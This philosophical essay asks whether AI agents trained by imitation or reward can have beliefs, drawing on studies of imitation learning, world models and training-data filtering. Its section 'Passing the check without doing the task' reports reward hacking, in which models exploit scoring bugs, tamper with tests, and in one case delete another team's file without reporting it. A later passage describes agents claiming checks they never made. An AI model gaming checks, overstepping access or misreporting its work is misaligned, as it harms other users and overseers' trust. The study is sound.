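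$$P(\text{key in 1} \mid do(\text{picks 1})) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The first calculation conditions on the action, which means assuming it happened for the usual reasons and inferring what those reasons probably were. The second treats the action as an intervention, written $do$, meaning that something other than the usual causes produced it. An intervention still affects what comes afterwards, since opening a box reveals its contents, but it is not evidence about what came before. For example, you learn something about where the file is when a colleague who knows the filing system opens "archive", but if you open it at random, you learn nothing until you see what is inside.

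The mistake also distorts how the copier responds to later evidence. Suppose it shakes box 1 before opening it. A box with the key rattles 80% of the time, and a box without it rattles 20% of the time. If there is no rattle, the probability that the key is in box 1 should fall from 50% to 20%. A copier that started from 90% will still put it at

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%$$

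The problem disappears if the agent can see what the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough for this. For example, a person and an agent may both read a file's path from the same search results. The problem returns if the person in the recording moved the spreadsheet to "archive" the week before and opens that folder from memory. An agent trained on many such recordings may learn to open a likely folder without checking where the file is, and then carry on as if it had known the file was there.

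Self-delusion affects the evidence for belief differently from causal confusion. The network that brakes for the light may have nothing that represents the pedestrian, whereas the deluded copier may well have a state that represents the key as being in box 1 and guides what it does next. If it does, we would be right to infer a belief from its behavior, though we would be mistaken to think it had found out where the key is.

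### Inferring what a writer believes

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained to predict text can come to represent what the text's author probably believes and wants, because this helps it predict what the author will write next.

Andreas showed how this could happen with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its articles came from authors who believed one set of propositions, a third from authors who believed another set, and a third from authors who believed both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed but didn't identify the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. A probe that read the network's activity halfway through an article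 identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

So the network had a state that carried information about an author's beliefs and affected what the network wrote, even though nobody had trained it to have that state. Andreas did not conclude that the network believed anything about the encyclopedia's subject. In Andreas's view, a model trained on text by people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and only the authors it simulates have beliefs. Andreas thinks that when a model simulates an author, it has beliefs in the same sense as software that plans a robot's movements.

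A model that writes its own article must also infer the author from what it has written so far. It begins with no particular author, happens to produce a proposition of one type, and continues as an author of that type. This does no harm because the author is fictional, so nothing outside the article could make the inference wrong. The same step misleads the copier with the boxes, because the location of a key doesn't depend on the model's own output. A tendency that keeps prose consistent can therefore make an agent overconfident about its surroundings.

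Later results limit how far this account applies to the agents people use now. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models tuned to interact with users predict ordinary text worse than the base models they came from, which have had only pretraining. The tuned models remained worse even after further training on prediction. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) had models predict individual people's choices in psychology experiments, with or without facts such as each person's age, education and clinical diagnoses. The facts made almost no difference (standardized effects between −0.02 and 0.02). This is only weak evidence against Andreas, because a person's age may not help predict which button they will press, and the test did not concern what people believed.

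### Learning to experiment from recordings

If the demonstrator in the box example had also started out ignorant and had shaken both boxes before choosing, a copier could have learned to shake them too, and would then have had the same evidence as the demonstrator. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that agents can learn such strategies from recordings alone.

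Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, with new causal links among them in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best variable to set. The agent learned only by imitating the expert. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D had the strongest influence on E.

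The agent experimented, discovered the new link and used it to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler rules could explain this, such as repeating whichever action had given E its highest value, or relying on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best strategy significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent also learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

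Self-delusion doesn't arise here, probably because the expert's experiments don't depend on hidden knowledge. The expert's first moves are equally likely whatever the causal links are, so conditioning on them and treating them as interventions give the same answer. When the expert later acts on what it has learned, the agent has seen the same results the expert has. Lampinen and colleagues present their work as complementing that of Ortega and colleagues, who argued that an agent can't in general learn to imitate an expert from demonstrations alone.

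They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object was correct. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could solve cases where the third feature was decisive, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

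This is the best evidence here that copying can produce something like a belief. No recording contained a case of D affecting E, so the agent must have learned this from its own experiments, and it then used the information to pursue a goal. This comes close to meeting Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for saying that a rat believes pressing a lever brings food. However, the environments had only a handful of variables and allowed few experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that learn from acting as well as copying to develop more robust strategies.

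### Giving up points to avoid pain

Models also reproduce human patterns on tasks they were not trained on. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, adapted the trade-off test that researchers use to look for pain in animals.

The models played a text game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt said that the goal was to get as many points as possible, but that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. The researchers varied the pain's intensity on a ten-point scale and, separately, in eight steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, the prompt said instead that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran every version 50 times on each of nine models. In a control version without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 all 50 times.

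A model counted as making a trade-off if most of its answers switched away from the highest-scoring option once the pain or pleasure passed some level. Four of the nine models made at least one trade-off. Cohere's Command R+ did so for pain and pleasure on both scales, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only for pain. GPT-4o made three of the four possible trade-offs, and GPT-4o mini made one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain and almost always preferred points to pleasure.

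Some responses suggest that the models understood the words differently from people. Command R+ went back to maximizing points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of the games with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain.

Copying could explain why some models give up points to avoid pain. People often write about what they would endure for a reward, and training on this writing could lead a model to treat severe pain as not worth one more point. Keeling and colleagues consider the similar possibility that a model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this to mimic them, without itself being motivated by pain. Copying explains the differences between models less well, because the models probably learned from broadly similar text. The researchers suggest that safety training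 made some models avoid any mention of pain, and that training to be helpful made some stick to the user's goal.

The results give little evidence that any model believed it was about to feel pain. A model that believed this and wanted to avoid pain would give up points, but so would a model that answered as a sensible person would. The results do suggest that the models distinguished degrees of pain and weighed them against points, which a habit of avoiding the word "pain" would not produce.

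### A model trained on ten million human choices

Centaur's training data is known to include the human behavior it was trained to imitate. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. The training loss counted only the people's choices, so it trained the model very directly to imitate human actions.

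The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while Llama assigned about 56% and the psychologists' models about 57%. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama in experiments that were new to it. One replaced the spaceships of a familiar task with magic carpets, one added a third option to a two-option game, and one tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

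Critics asked whether Centaur used what the participants saw or just patterns in their earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of four tasks. Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced by an order to press J every time, and on two when only the past choices remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions, although it did better with the original transcripts. The result with the order to press J is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if a transcript shows someone pressing various keys, a good predictor of that person should ignore the order.

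Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the objection more broadly by training smaller models on the same data and removing information from 27 experiments. They scaled each model's score so that 1 was its performance with the full transcript and 0 was chance. Without instructions, the score fell only to 0.84. When they replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", it fell to −0.12. With only the choices left, it was −0.26. So past choices are not enough in general, although they were in some of Liu and Ding's tasks. A model that merely lacked information could have stayed at chance, so the altered transcripts seem to have also pushed these models toward wrong predictions. This is a reason for caution about the exact size of the effect.

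A harder test is to let Centaur make all the choices itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave it two options that produced a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and swapped the odds after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than Llama did when it could see that learner's earlier choices. When it saw only its own earlier choices, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it chose the same option from soon after the start until the end. Namazova and colleagues explain that a model can predict well and still fail this way because someone who plays this game repeats their last choice on most trials, so predicting a repeat is right nearly every time except when the player switches.

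This resembles the copycat problem. Centaur may also be treating its own run of identical choices as a sign that the player has a reason to stay, which would be something like self-delusion, but the experiment doesn't test for that. Evidence from another game with two options, the horizon task, is mixed. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. The two groups measured different things, so Centaur may match people's average score without adjusting to the situation as they do.

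Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing gives Centaur the basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a move toward "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

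Centaur acts like people because its extra training was meant to make it copy them, so if it explores an unfamiliar option as a curious person would, we shouldn't take this as a sign of curiosity. But we can't tell what it learned just from knowing that it learned by copying. The magic-carpet result suggests that it learned something about the structure of the task, while the runs that never adapted suggest that it learned a habit. It may have learned some of both.

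### Reasoning and human-like updating

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) directly studies how people and models revise their opinions as they get evidence. Players are given four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One, chosen at random, shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then says which one is different. If the first press shows red, the probability that the pressed button is the different one should rise from 25% to 37.5%. If it shows green, the probability should fall to about 6%.

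The researchers recruited 50 people, 46 of whom finished 100 games each, and ran more than 55,000 games with language models. People named the right button about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. To tell whether players lost because they tried the wrong buttons or because they drew poor conclusions from the results, the researchers calculated how often players would have won if they had drawn the best possible conclusion from the evidence they had collected.

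When models reasoned at length before answering, they drew much better conclusions, sometimes better than people's. The researchers also fitted a simple model of updating to each player, with one parameter that showed whether early or late evidence counted too much. In one game, the evidence first favored button C and then button A. With little reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b continued to favor C, whereas with more reasoning it switched. In general, reasoning moved models closer to skilled people on these measures. (The "beliefs" in this analysis are quantities that the researchers inferred from choices. They did not read them from inside the models.)

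Reasoning helped much less with choosing which buttons to try, and the best quarter of people were still clearly better at this than any model tested. That makes the result of Lampinen and colleagues look less general, since their imitators had learned to collect evidence well.

Copying human choices probably doesn't fully explain why updating improved. On this task, leading models that reasoned behaved more like people than did models trained directly on human choices, such as Centaur. The leading models also differ in other ways, but the same model became more human-like when it reasoned for longer, which is harder to explain by a difference in training data. Copying may still have contributed, because models learn from human text what careful reasoning looks like. But there is only one correct way to update on a red or a green, so any two players who get close to it will resemble each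 other, even if neither copied the other.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues. Using about 26 million responses from 208,000 people, they found that training models to reason or follow instructions makes them worse at predicting what people do. The gap was among the largest in experiments on reasoning, where people often make systematic mistakes. They suggest that base models may have learned these mistakes from human text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. With the four buttons, skilled people are close to the correct answer, so a model can resemble them just by getting better at the problem. If an agent makes typical human mistakes, copying is a more likely explanation, because getting better at the problem would have removed them.

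## What training for task success adds

Suppose an agent has to copy figures into a spreadsheet. Training on recordings of people teaches it to open the folder the person opened, even if that was the wrong folder. Training for task success rewards it only if the figures end up in the right spreadsheet. Its behavior then depends on where files actually are as well as on what people did, which might make it better evidence of belief. But this training also reinforces any habits and tricks that earn the reward.

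### Rewards that don't depend on seeming to believe

If someone has moved the spreadsheet and an agent tries to open it in "reports", the command fails, however confident the agent's reasoning sounds and however many people have kept spreadsheets in folders with that name. A person who read the reasoning might think the agent knew where the file was and reward it for that. If the reward depends on whether the command works, the agent can't earn it by seeming to have a belief.

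Training for task success weakens the argument from mimicry, which requires that a receiver's reaction explain the resemblance. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that models diverge from pure mimics to the extent that developers train them to give right answers or reach goals rather than to behave like people. They say the same about systems with parts that serve to represent things, such as maps and calculators. They also don't count it as mimicry when one animal copies another to match its success at a hard task. An agent that copied the way people search for files, and kept that method because it found them, would be like that animal. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't withdraw their argument for such systems, but they say it becomes more complicated to apply.

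In the example about the capital of California, the model's answer depends on what people wrote, not on which city is the capital. Rewarding task success makes an agent's actions depend on the facts too. If the file system had worked differently, different commands would have succeeded, and training would have strengthened those commands even if the recordings of human behavior had stayed the same.

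Animal behavior is also shaped by success, through rewards during an animal's life and through natural selection, and researchers accept some of that behavior as evidence of belief. An agent trained by reward alone would be roughly comparable to a laboratory rat. But rats with enough practice keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and plovers drag a wing as if injured because doing so worked for their ancestors. So even if an agent trained by reward alone didn't copy its behavior from people who have beliefs, that behavior could still be a habit.

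Whether reward favors beliefs over habits depends on the tasks. In the invented case where a search prints one path 95% of the time and otherwise also prints the path of an old backup, an agent that tracks which file is current always succeeds. An agent that reuses any printed path succeeds 97.5% of the time, because it guesses correctly in half of the cases with two paths. The way developers choose tasks can make this small difference matter more. The Qwen team drops tasks on which every attempt succeeds, from which its agent would learn nothing anyway. Here, that would leave only the tasks with two paths.

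Training would therefore concentrate on the cases in which the habit fails. The agent might learn to keep track of which file is current, or it might just learn to open the file with the latest date, which would work until someone edited the backup.

### The world-model theorem

An agent with only a few goals might manage by habit alone, but it is harder to see how an agent with many goals could. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent has at least two possible actions, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to any given next state. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and chooses its actions without randomness.

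A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to some depth $n > 1$. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability $p$, this agent must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)p$, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

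Richens and colleagues proved that we can then work out approximate values for all the transition probabilities just from what the agent chooses to do. They call these values a world model. If $q$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{q}$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat{q} - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that a "save" button works 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start by pressing A, in which case the save button must work at most $k$ times in 100 tries, or it can start by pressing B, in which case the save button must work more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 40, a competent agent starts with B, because the save button will almost certainly work more than 40 times. If $k$ is 90, it starts with A. We can raise $k$ gradually and see where the agent switches from B to A. If it switches near 70, we can infer that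 the save button works with probability about 0.7, without looking inside the agent or trying the button ourselves.

An agent that performs imperfectly may switch too early or too late, and the formula gives the maximum error this can cause in the estimate. With a true probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must have picked up accurate information if it can pursue goals with enough steps.

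Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem does not extend to agents that are optimal only at goals about the very next state, because those agents' choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. The habit of reusing a printed path resembles this case, since the habit concerns only the next command. Competent agents may also know little about very rare events.

No real agent is competent at every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about these agents. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. It is unclear how far this result applies to an environment as complicated as a computer desktop.

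Agents that use computers also see only what is on the screen, and their choices are partly random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. Oddly, after the first choice, an agent can achieve the goals used in the proof by acting at random, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result also depends on goals being about the actual state of the world. An agent whose goals are only about what it observes may not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, an agent rewarded whenever the screen shows "saved" has less need to keep track of whether the file was saved.

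### Is a world model enough for belief?

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still loosely defined. In the theorem, it means information about what each action would lead to, which is close to what Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats. A rat that believes pressing the lever brings food has information about the probability of food after a press. The agent in the theorem also acts differently when its goal changes, which is much of what Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion requires.

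A belief that the spreadsheet is in "archive" is about the current state rather than what an action would do. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent can see the current state, so it doesn't show that the agent keeps track of anything hidden. At most, it supports attributing general beliefs to the agent, such as that deleting a folder deletes the files inside it. To protect the spreadsheet, the agent would have to combine this belief with information about where the spreadsheet is.

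A world model of this kind may satisfy dispositionalists, but partly because the theorem assumes most of what they ask for. An agent that does almost as well as possible at a huge range of goals already has many of the dispositions of someone with true beliefs about its environment. It is hard to tell whether a real agent performs this well when we can test it on only some goals.

For representationalists, the theorem leaves the main question open. It applies to anything that makes the right choices, whatever happens inside it, so it would also apply to a version of Block's lookup machine that stored actions instead of conversations. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything about its environment.

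Beliefs can also be false, whereas the theorem recovers the true probabilities. The same method can recover the agent's own picture of its environment if we assume the agent acts almost optimally according to that picture. But a skeptic about belief will not grant that the agent has such a picture.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The theorem concerns agents that achieve their goals, but training rewards attempts that pass a check, and an attempt can pass without achieving what the developer wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on the group's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the setup.

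A case from December 2026 resembles the request to delete "archive". The safety company Gray Swan tested whether agents take shortcuts that fool a scoring system or defeat the purpose of the task. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A program that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

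*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes this behavior easy to identify by giving agents programming tasks that they can't complete honestly. One of the expected answers in the test file is wrong, so a correct program always fails a test, and an agent that passes them all must have cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger ones generally did so more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the same problems with an explicit rule against modifying the tests or writing special code for particular inputs. Agents that find a task impossible are supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

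Newer models don't all cheat more. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. How often an agent cheats therefore seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, and cheating isn't an inevitable result of rewarding success.

Cheating doesn't show that an agent lacks beliefs. The agent in Gray Swan's test may have had no information that the other team needed the file. Or it may have had this information but no goal that gave it a reason to spare the file. Only the first possibility involves a missing belief. METR found that models could say their behavior was not what users wanted, and that they disavowed cheating when asked. This suggests that they had relevant information, although they could have learned to say such things by copying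 what people write.

Cheating shows that rewarding success may not train an agent to keep track of what we care about. If the program that scores the moved-file task checks only whether "reports" contains the right figures, the agent gets no extra reward for knowing where the original spreadsheet is. It may instead learn about the check. It could still have beliefs, but they might not be the ones its success suggests.

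### Accurate predictions and incoherent maps

A system can also do very well on a fair test without a coherent model of the subject being tested. The best-known examples are models trained to predict, not to earn rewards, but they are relevant whenever we infer what a system represents from its success rate.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, given the start, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest routes. Almost all the turns it predicted were legal, and it found the shortest route for new trips 97% of the time. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds. When they replaced 10%, the share fell below one in ten.

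They use a version of Connect 4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows to show how near-perfect accuracy can be misleading. Players drop disks into columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Another of their models learned from random wandering through the city. It handled detours much better, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. They concluded that even this model was far from recovering the true map.

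Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a highly accurate map inside this second model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the model's activations when the taxi was there. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose a turn that was right from the new position. It failed mainly because it lost track of its position on the map, especially when it had made many turns and was still far from its destination, a situation its training had rarely covered.

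In their tests, the model trained only on shortest routes had a worse map, with just 12.7% of intersections meeting the same standard. It had also seen far fewer routes (2.9 million, compared with 91 million), but another model trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes reached only 17.1%. So the quality of a model's routes doesn't prove whether it has a map.

Training for task success may teach an agent more about its surroundings than showing it only experts, because an agent that makes its own attempts takes wrong turns and finds out where they lead. But once it succeeds reliably, it may try as few routes as the experts do.

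In another example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. The model seems to have relied on rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for forces.

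In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to details of the training setup. The original model had divided space into 7,000 bins along each axis and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Models that could use a long record of past positions learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, while those limited to the most recent positions learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. All these models can predict orbits, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of model made the predictions.

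### Reward without demonstrations

If imitation is the source of the problem, developers could skip the stage in which agents copy demonstrations. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It rewarded a base model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. It gave the model no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. On problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's success rate rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

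R1-Zero also began to write longer reasoning, going back over earlier steps and trying other approaches. A person who finds and corrects a mistake is normally revising a belief about the problem. Nobody had shown R1-Zero examples of reasoning like this during reinforcement learning, and the model kept doing it because it led to more correct answers.

But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human text, including text in which people notice their own mistakes. Reward can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, and R1-Zero probably wrote its first corrections because people write such things. Rewarding correct answers then made the corrections common because they helped. That makes them better evidence than a chatbot's apologies, because writing "wait, that's wrong" at random would not have improved the answers much. To help, the corrections had to come at least partly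 in response to actual errors.

Systems that never learned from human data would provide a clearer test of whether actions show beliefs. R1-Zero was first trained to imitate human text, so it shows only that a model can learn a great deal from reward after that training ends.

### Proofs that no one had written

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had no human solution to copy, so they can't have memorized the proofs. They could still draw on human mathematics, and some had human help. Proof checkers, which are programs that test every step of an argument, accepted the proofs. If the systems produced these proofs by copying humans, they must have copied something as general as how to find valid arguments. A system that can find valid arguments in unfamiliar cases must be sensitive to which conclusions follow from which premises.

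A skeptic could give the proof checker some of the credit for a system's success, but the checker doesn't explain how the system chooses useful steps. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with ten plausible continuations, only one of them valid. A system that guessed whole proofs would have $10^{100}$ to choose from. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately, the system needs at most 1,000 tries and no opinion about which steps are valid. But most valid steps lead nowhere, and a long proof allows too many of them to try them all, so the system (or its human guide) still has to choose the ones that help.

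So the proofs are good evidence that AI systems can make long chains of inferences that no person had made before. This supports the claim that they have beliefs, on views that treat logical inference as a sign of belief, such as the one in *The Lower Bounds of Belief*. The proofs are weaker evidence that a system believes what it has proved, because we can't make a theorem false to see whether the system's behavior changes, as we can by moving a spreadsheet an agent is using.

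Stalnaker's definition of belief also has trouble with mathematical truths. Such a truth holds in every possible situation, so the actions that would satisfy someone's desires if it were true are the ones that would satisfy them anyway. Taken literally, the definition implies that everyone already believes every theorem. Stalnaker responded by treating these beliefs as beliefs about what mathematical sentences say. On that approach, we would want to know whether the system relies on the theorem in later work and rejects similar statements that are false. A finished proof doesn't show whether it does, and it is little evidence about whether another agent, working on an ordinary computer, has a belief about where a file is.

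### When a person or a model gives the reward

Many tasks have no program that can check the result, so developers have a person or another model score the attempts. Training then again depends on an observer that may respond to signs of belief. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that training a language model with rewards for seeming humanlike reinforces the structure of mimicry.

Suppose that an agent ends its work on the moved file with the sentence "I checked that the figures are in the current version." The sentence doesn't affect the reward if a program scores the work by inspecting the spreadsheet, but it may raise the reward if a grader reads the agent's account, whether or not the agent checked. Say that, before training for task success, agents that checked would write the sentence 90% of the time and agents that hadn't would write it 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the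 sentence is fairly good evidence that the agent checked. If training leads both kinds of agent to write it 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 1 and the sentence is no longer evidence that the agent checked.

A grader that also looks at the agent's actions is harder to satisfy with words alone. UI-TARS-2, for example, used screenshots as well as text to score its own attempts. But screenshots don't show everything, and an agent that reached a page that looked right by luck could score the same as one that knew where to go.

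Rewards for success can conflict with rewards for pleasing a reader. DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, which made it hard for people to follow. When DeepSeek trained the later model R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

People decide what these programs check, so the scores still depend partly on human judgment. But a program that inspects a spreadsheet gives the same score whether the agent is confident or hesitant. If an agent is trained with rewards from both people and programs, going to the right file may therefore be better evidence of belief than anything it writes about having found it.

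## Controlling what the agent was trained on

Even if developers reward an agent only for finding the right file, its first attempts rely on habits it learned from human text. But developers choose the training data, so they have some control over what the agent can learn. They could leave out the examples it might copy, train an agent without human examples, or work out which examples led to a particular action. They could also build a second agent that copies the same actions but lacks the belief, and see how often it passes the same test.

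### An AI in a box

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness that depends on controlling what a system has learned. They write in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* that nearly every adult easily grasps ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and body swapping. They think that something with no conscious experience would find these ideas very hard to understand. A tester would therefore ask an AI increasingly difficult questions about them, and at the hardest level would check whether it came up with such an idea by itself.

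An AI that had read what people say about consciousness could just repeat it. Schneider and Turner would therefore keep the AI in a "box" until the test was over, without access to the internet or any information about consciousness or neuroscience. They would count an AI that passed as conscious but draw no conclusion from a failure, since an infant would fail too.

Udell and Schwitzgebel, in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that it would be hard to decide what the AI may learn. One of Schneider's sample questions is whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, the AI has to know what survival is, and it may need words for fear or sadness. It should be able to discuss a film about people swapping jobs, but a film about people swapping bodies should baffle it unless it is conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake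 of argument that developers could find this "sweet spot" between teaching the AI too little and too much.

Their main objection is that the test has an "audience problem". The people who want the test worry that a machine could seem conscious without the right internal structure. But a machine with the wrong structure might also give good answers from inside the box, so these people should still worry after a machine passes. People who never had this worry don't need the test.

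This objection matters less if we only want to know whether a system copied its behavior. If an agent had nobody to copy, that should reduce any doubt about its beliefs that rests on the possibility of copying, but it gives no reason to change their mind to a psychofunctionalist who doubts that the agent has beliefs because it is built so differently from a human. Controlling the training data is therefore a relevant response to the gaming problem, which is a doubt about copying.

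### Withholding one behavior

We can't remove every example of people acting on beliefs from an agent's training data and still expect it to do office tasks, but we might be able to remove examples of one kind of behavior. Suppose developers remove every text and recording in which someone moves a file out of a folder to save it before deleting the folder. They keep manuals explaining that deleting a folder deletes its contents, and recordings of people searching for files. After the agent finds the spreadsheet in the "archive" folder, they ask it to delete the folder. If it moves the spreadsheet out first, it can't have learned this routine from examples of people doing the same. It may have worked out what to do from where the file was and what deletion does.

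The developers would also need a second agent trained on the complete data. Suppose this agent rescues the spreadsheet 80% of the time. If the first agent does so 75% of the time, the examples missing from its training explain little of the second agent's success. If the first agent does so only 10% of the time, those examples probably explain most of it, unless the filter also removed something any agent would need, such as the explanations of what deletion does.

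Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On questions where a model had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities, and the models stayed largely ignorant through 10,000 steps of further training on text about the missing subject.

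They also had to make sure their questions measured knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, which had four options per question. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Developers who tried to withhold a behavior would need similar checks, because an agent that was only using a shortcut might appear to have learned the behavior from somewhere.

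When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so they could use facts they had just read even though they had not learned them in training. This is encouraging for our experiment, because an agent that has never seen anyone rescue a file must still be able to use the search output.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Acting on beliefs is more like a general tendency, and no list of words would identify the documents that show people doing it, so filtering is unlikely to remove it.

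### Can anyone vet the training text?

Birch objects that nobody can remove every reference to human feelings and experiences from a language model's training text. The objection is stronger for belief, because even a recipe that warns about hot oil shows someone acting on what they think is true. If developers removed all such text, they would have almost nothing left to train on.

But researchers don't need to remove everything from the training data to test for a particular belief. A chatbot with an incentive to seem sentient could use any text the filter missed, whereas that text would help an agent with inherited habits only if one of those habits happened to fit the test. An imperfect filter could therefore be more useful for testing belief than for testing sentience.

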